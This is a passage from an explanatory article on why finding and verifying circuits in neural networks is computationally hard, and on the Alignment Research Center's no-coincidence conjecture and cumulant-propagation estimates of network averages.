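The third problem in the table is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be small. One way to solve it is to remove the units one at a time, in any order, and run what is left after each removal. If the network gives a different answer once all its units are gone, the answer must change at some point. The units present just before the first change form the circuit, and the unit whose removal caused the change is the breaking point. A network with 1,000 units needs at most 1,000 removals, although it has 2^1000 possible circuits.

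The resulting circuit may contain many units that do nothing useful, and the researcher knows only that one of them matters. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works in a similar way, removing one component at a time and leaving it out if the behaviour hardly changes. They argue that such methods are suited to this easier problem, which would explain why they sometimes produce interesting circuits but often fail to find minimal ones.

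Other useful questions are also easy to answer. A researcher can find units that respond to a concept by running examples with and without it and keeping the units that exceed some threshold only on the examples with it. She can measure how much redundancy protects an answer on one input by choosing ten units and testing every combination of removals, which takes 1,024 runs. The number of runs doubles with each unit she adds to the test, but it doesn't grow with the size of the rest of the network.

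### What worst-case results say about trained networks

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The friendship network's weights were chosen to encode a difficult puzzle, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent produces weights like that.

Computer scientists often solve NP-complete problems in practice because many real examples have structure that good programs can exploit. This is especially true of the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the small-circuit problem for one input can be efficiently translated into such a formula, so researchers could try those programs on networks. Researchers don't expect the version for all inputs to have an efficient translation of this kind.

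They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often give conflicting results and miss important parts of the computation. This evidence covers only the methods people have tried.

Training can also change the problem. A search program found much smaller circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models than in ordinary models. Nobody knows whether these are the smallest circuits in either kind of model, because the theorems show that finding the smallest may be infeasible. But researchers can still use and test the circuits they have.

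Counting circuits is also hard. Méloux and colleagues counted them exhaustively in a tiny XOR network, but nobody could do the same for a language model.

### Does every surprise have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the AlgZoo collection of tiny networks, starts from a much more hopeful idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to turn this idea into a precise statement about logic circuits.

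They use *reversible* circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

P is surprising because it would be very unlikely to hold by chance. When n = 10, about a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all the 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none would be roughly one in 10^445.

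A circuit can easily have P for a reason, though. If it flips every bit, then an input that ends in ten zeros produces an output that ends in ten ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with P has a structural reason that can be written down briefly. More exactly, there is a checking program that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept;
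- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The 99% figure allows for explanations that fall short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same estimate as before, there is about a 37% chance that it has P. The checker has to accept the circuits that do have P, and the only structure it can use is the unchanged first n bits, so it will also accept many similar circuits without P. Accepting a circuit therefore shows that P would not be an outrageous coincidence, but it doesn't prove P.

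If the checker could never make this kind of mistake, every circuit with P would have a short proof that it has P. That would imply NP = coNP, roughly that short evidence exists for "no" answers whenever it exists for "yes" answers. Most computer scientists think this is false. ARC's version is much weaker, but ARC suspects that if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has P by luck. Others doubt that ARC's version is true. *refuting NCP*, a page of informal notes, predicts that the principle holds for many roughly compressible systems but not in general.

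### Luck, selection and Wolfram's arrays

The conjecture seems to contradict Wolfram's view that most of his trained arrays just "happen to work", but whether it does depends on how surprising their success is. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the principle doesn't cover every coincidence. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, so about ten of them should have any given property that occurs 1% of the time, and those ten need no special explanation.

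A search that tries enough arrays may likewise find one whose pattern dies after exactly 50 steps, and the explanation may be little more than that the search continued until it found one. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to include the fact that training picked an unusual set of weights out of many candidates, without showing why those weights have the property being explained.

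Selection is a much weaker explanation for a network's success on problems that weren't used in the search. Guessing would have given the network that adds modulo 113 only about 79 correct answers on the roughly 8,900 sums outside its training data. The network got nearly all of those sums right, and Nanda and colleagues found out why. A language model's success at predicting new text is surprising in the same way.

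However, ARC doesn't expect people to understand the reason. Its explanations could be as long and unreadable as the network's list of weights, provided a program can use them, so they need not be explanatory shortcuts. ARC could find the complete account it hopes for, one that a computer can use, even if Wolfram is right that there is no general human-level account.

### Estimating an average without running the network

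To make this hope testable, ARC asks whether an explanation can improve predictions of a network's average behaviour. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of disaster is one in 10^18. Someone who only ran the system on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to see it happen once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each from a few million runs and multiply the results.

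ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is deduced from a network's structure instead of extrapolated from its behaviour on sample inputs. Such an estimate is usually heuristic, since it treats unknown details as random until someone points out a reason not to. In its *matching sampling principle*, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that allows a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

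Someone could cheat by writing an explanation that just states the average. ARC therefore requires the method to answer questions about the network, chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list all the answers. Another version also covers finding the explanation: a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training does.

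The principle doesn't require a shortcut through any single run. The estimate may use as much computation as the runs it replaces, so the principle doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem. An average can be easy to find even when individual results are not. One example is the average share of black cells in rule 30 after a random first row.

### The bell-curve method

ARC's main results use *cumulant propagation*, which follows a summary of all possible inputs through the network layer by layer. For example, let X and Y be independent random inputs that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two units compute H = max(0, X) and K = max(0, Y), and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, H − K). The aim is to find this last unit's average output.

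Calculus shows that H and K each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the difference H − K has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If H − K followed a bell curve, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329. This estimate is higher than the true value of 0.282 because H − K doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when X and Y are both negative.

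*Cumulants* are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first order gives the averages, and the second gives the variances and covariances. All later orders are 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Including the fourth cumulant of H − K lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of terms, which usually brings its input much closer to a bell curve, so a few orders of cumulants can be enough.

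In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) develop this method for networks of ordinary layers with random weights and bell-curve inputs. If each layer has n units, one run takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a typical error of ε, or about n²/ε² operations in total. They prove that their best method needs only about n/ε² operations if the number of layers stays fixed and ε is at most about 1/n. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but their experiments use ReLUs.

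With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling, though the theory implies that they would do better in a wide enough network. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the program for the hardware.

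The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the output was 1 only when a value exceeded 3, and limited sampling to the computation needed for 5,695 runs. Sampling is then nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event that happens twice in a million runs, because the event will almost certainly not occur in the sample. For probabilities of about that size, their method had a typical error of less than 30%.

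### From random weights to trained ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results don't yet explain anything a developer would want explained. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton describes them as part of the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, and the hope is to update the explanation after each step.

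He expects that to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops all of them would miss what the network has learned. The explanation would have to specify which ones to keep. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but had not solved that case.

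Wu and colleagues also list as open problems very deep networks, narrow networks, and inputs known only through examples, such as human text. They suggest the average behaviour of cellular automata as another test of the general idea. ARC expects networks that apply the same weights repeatedly to be much harder than ordinary layered ones, because the repetition lets them act as general-purpose computers and lets complicated structure arise even from random weights. Step-by-step generation also reuses its weights, so a solution for single forward passes might not extend to long runs.

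### When is an explanation worth seeking?

The hardness of finding the smallest circuit should rarely deter anyone from looking for an explanation. An investigator who wants to know why a model refused a loan can use a circuit with some superfluous units, as long as interventions confirm that it includes the important ones. This hardness matters more for claims that a behaviour *needs* a certain number of units, because finding a circuit of 200 units that is sufficient doesn't rule out one of 50.

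Because verification is hard, someone who has to guarantee that a model will never do something may have to settle for a narrower guarantee, about a small range of inputs or a small component. This difficulty is also a reason to look for an explanation, since trying every case is infeasible for a large network. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs were much shorter than brute-force proofs because they used an explanation of how the model works.

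A developer can't yet use ARC's results to determine whether a trained model is safe. The results would matter most to someone deciding which research to fund, particularly someone worried about failures too rare to show up in tests. The no-coincidence conjecture is less useful for that decision because, even if true, it would mean only that a reason exists and wouldn't provide a way to find it. Still, ARC treats the conjecture as a test of its plans, and writes that a refutation might lead it to stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction.
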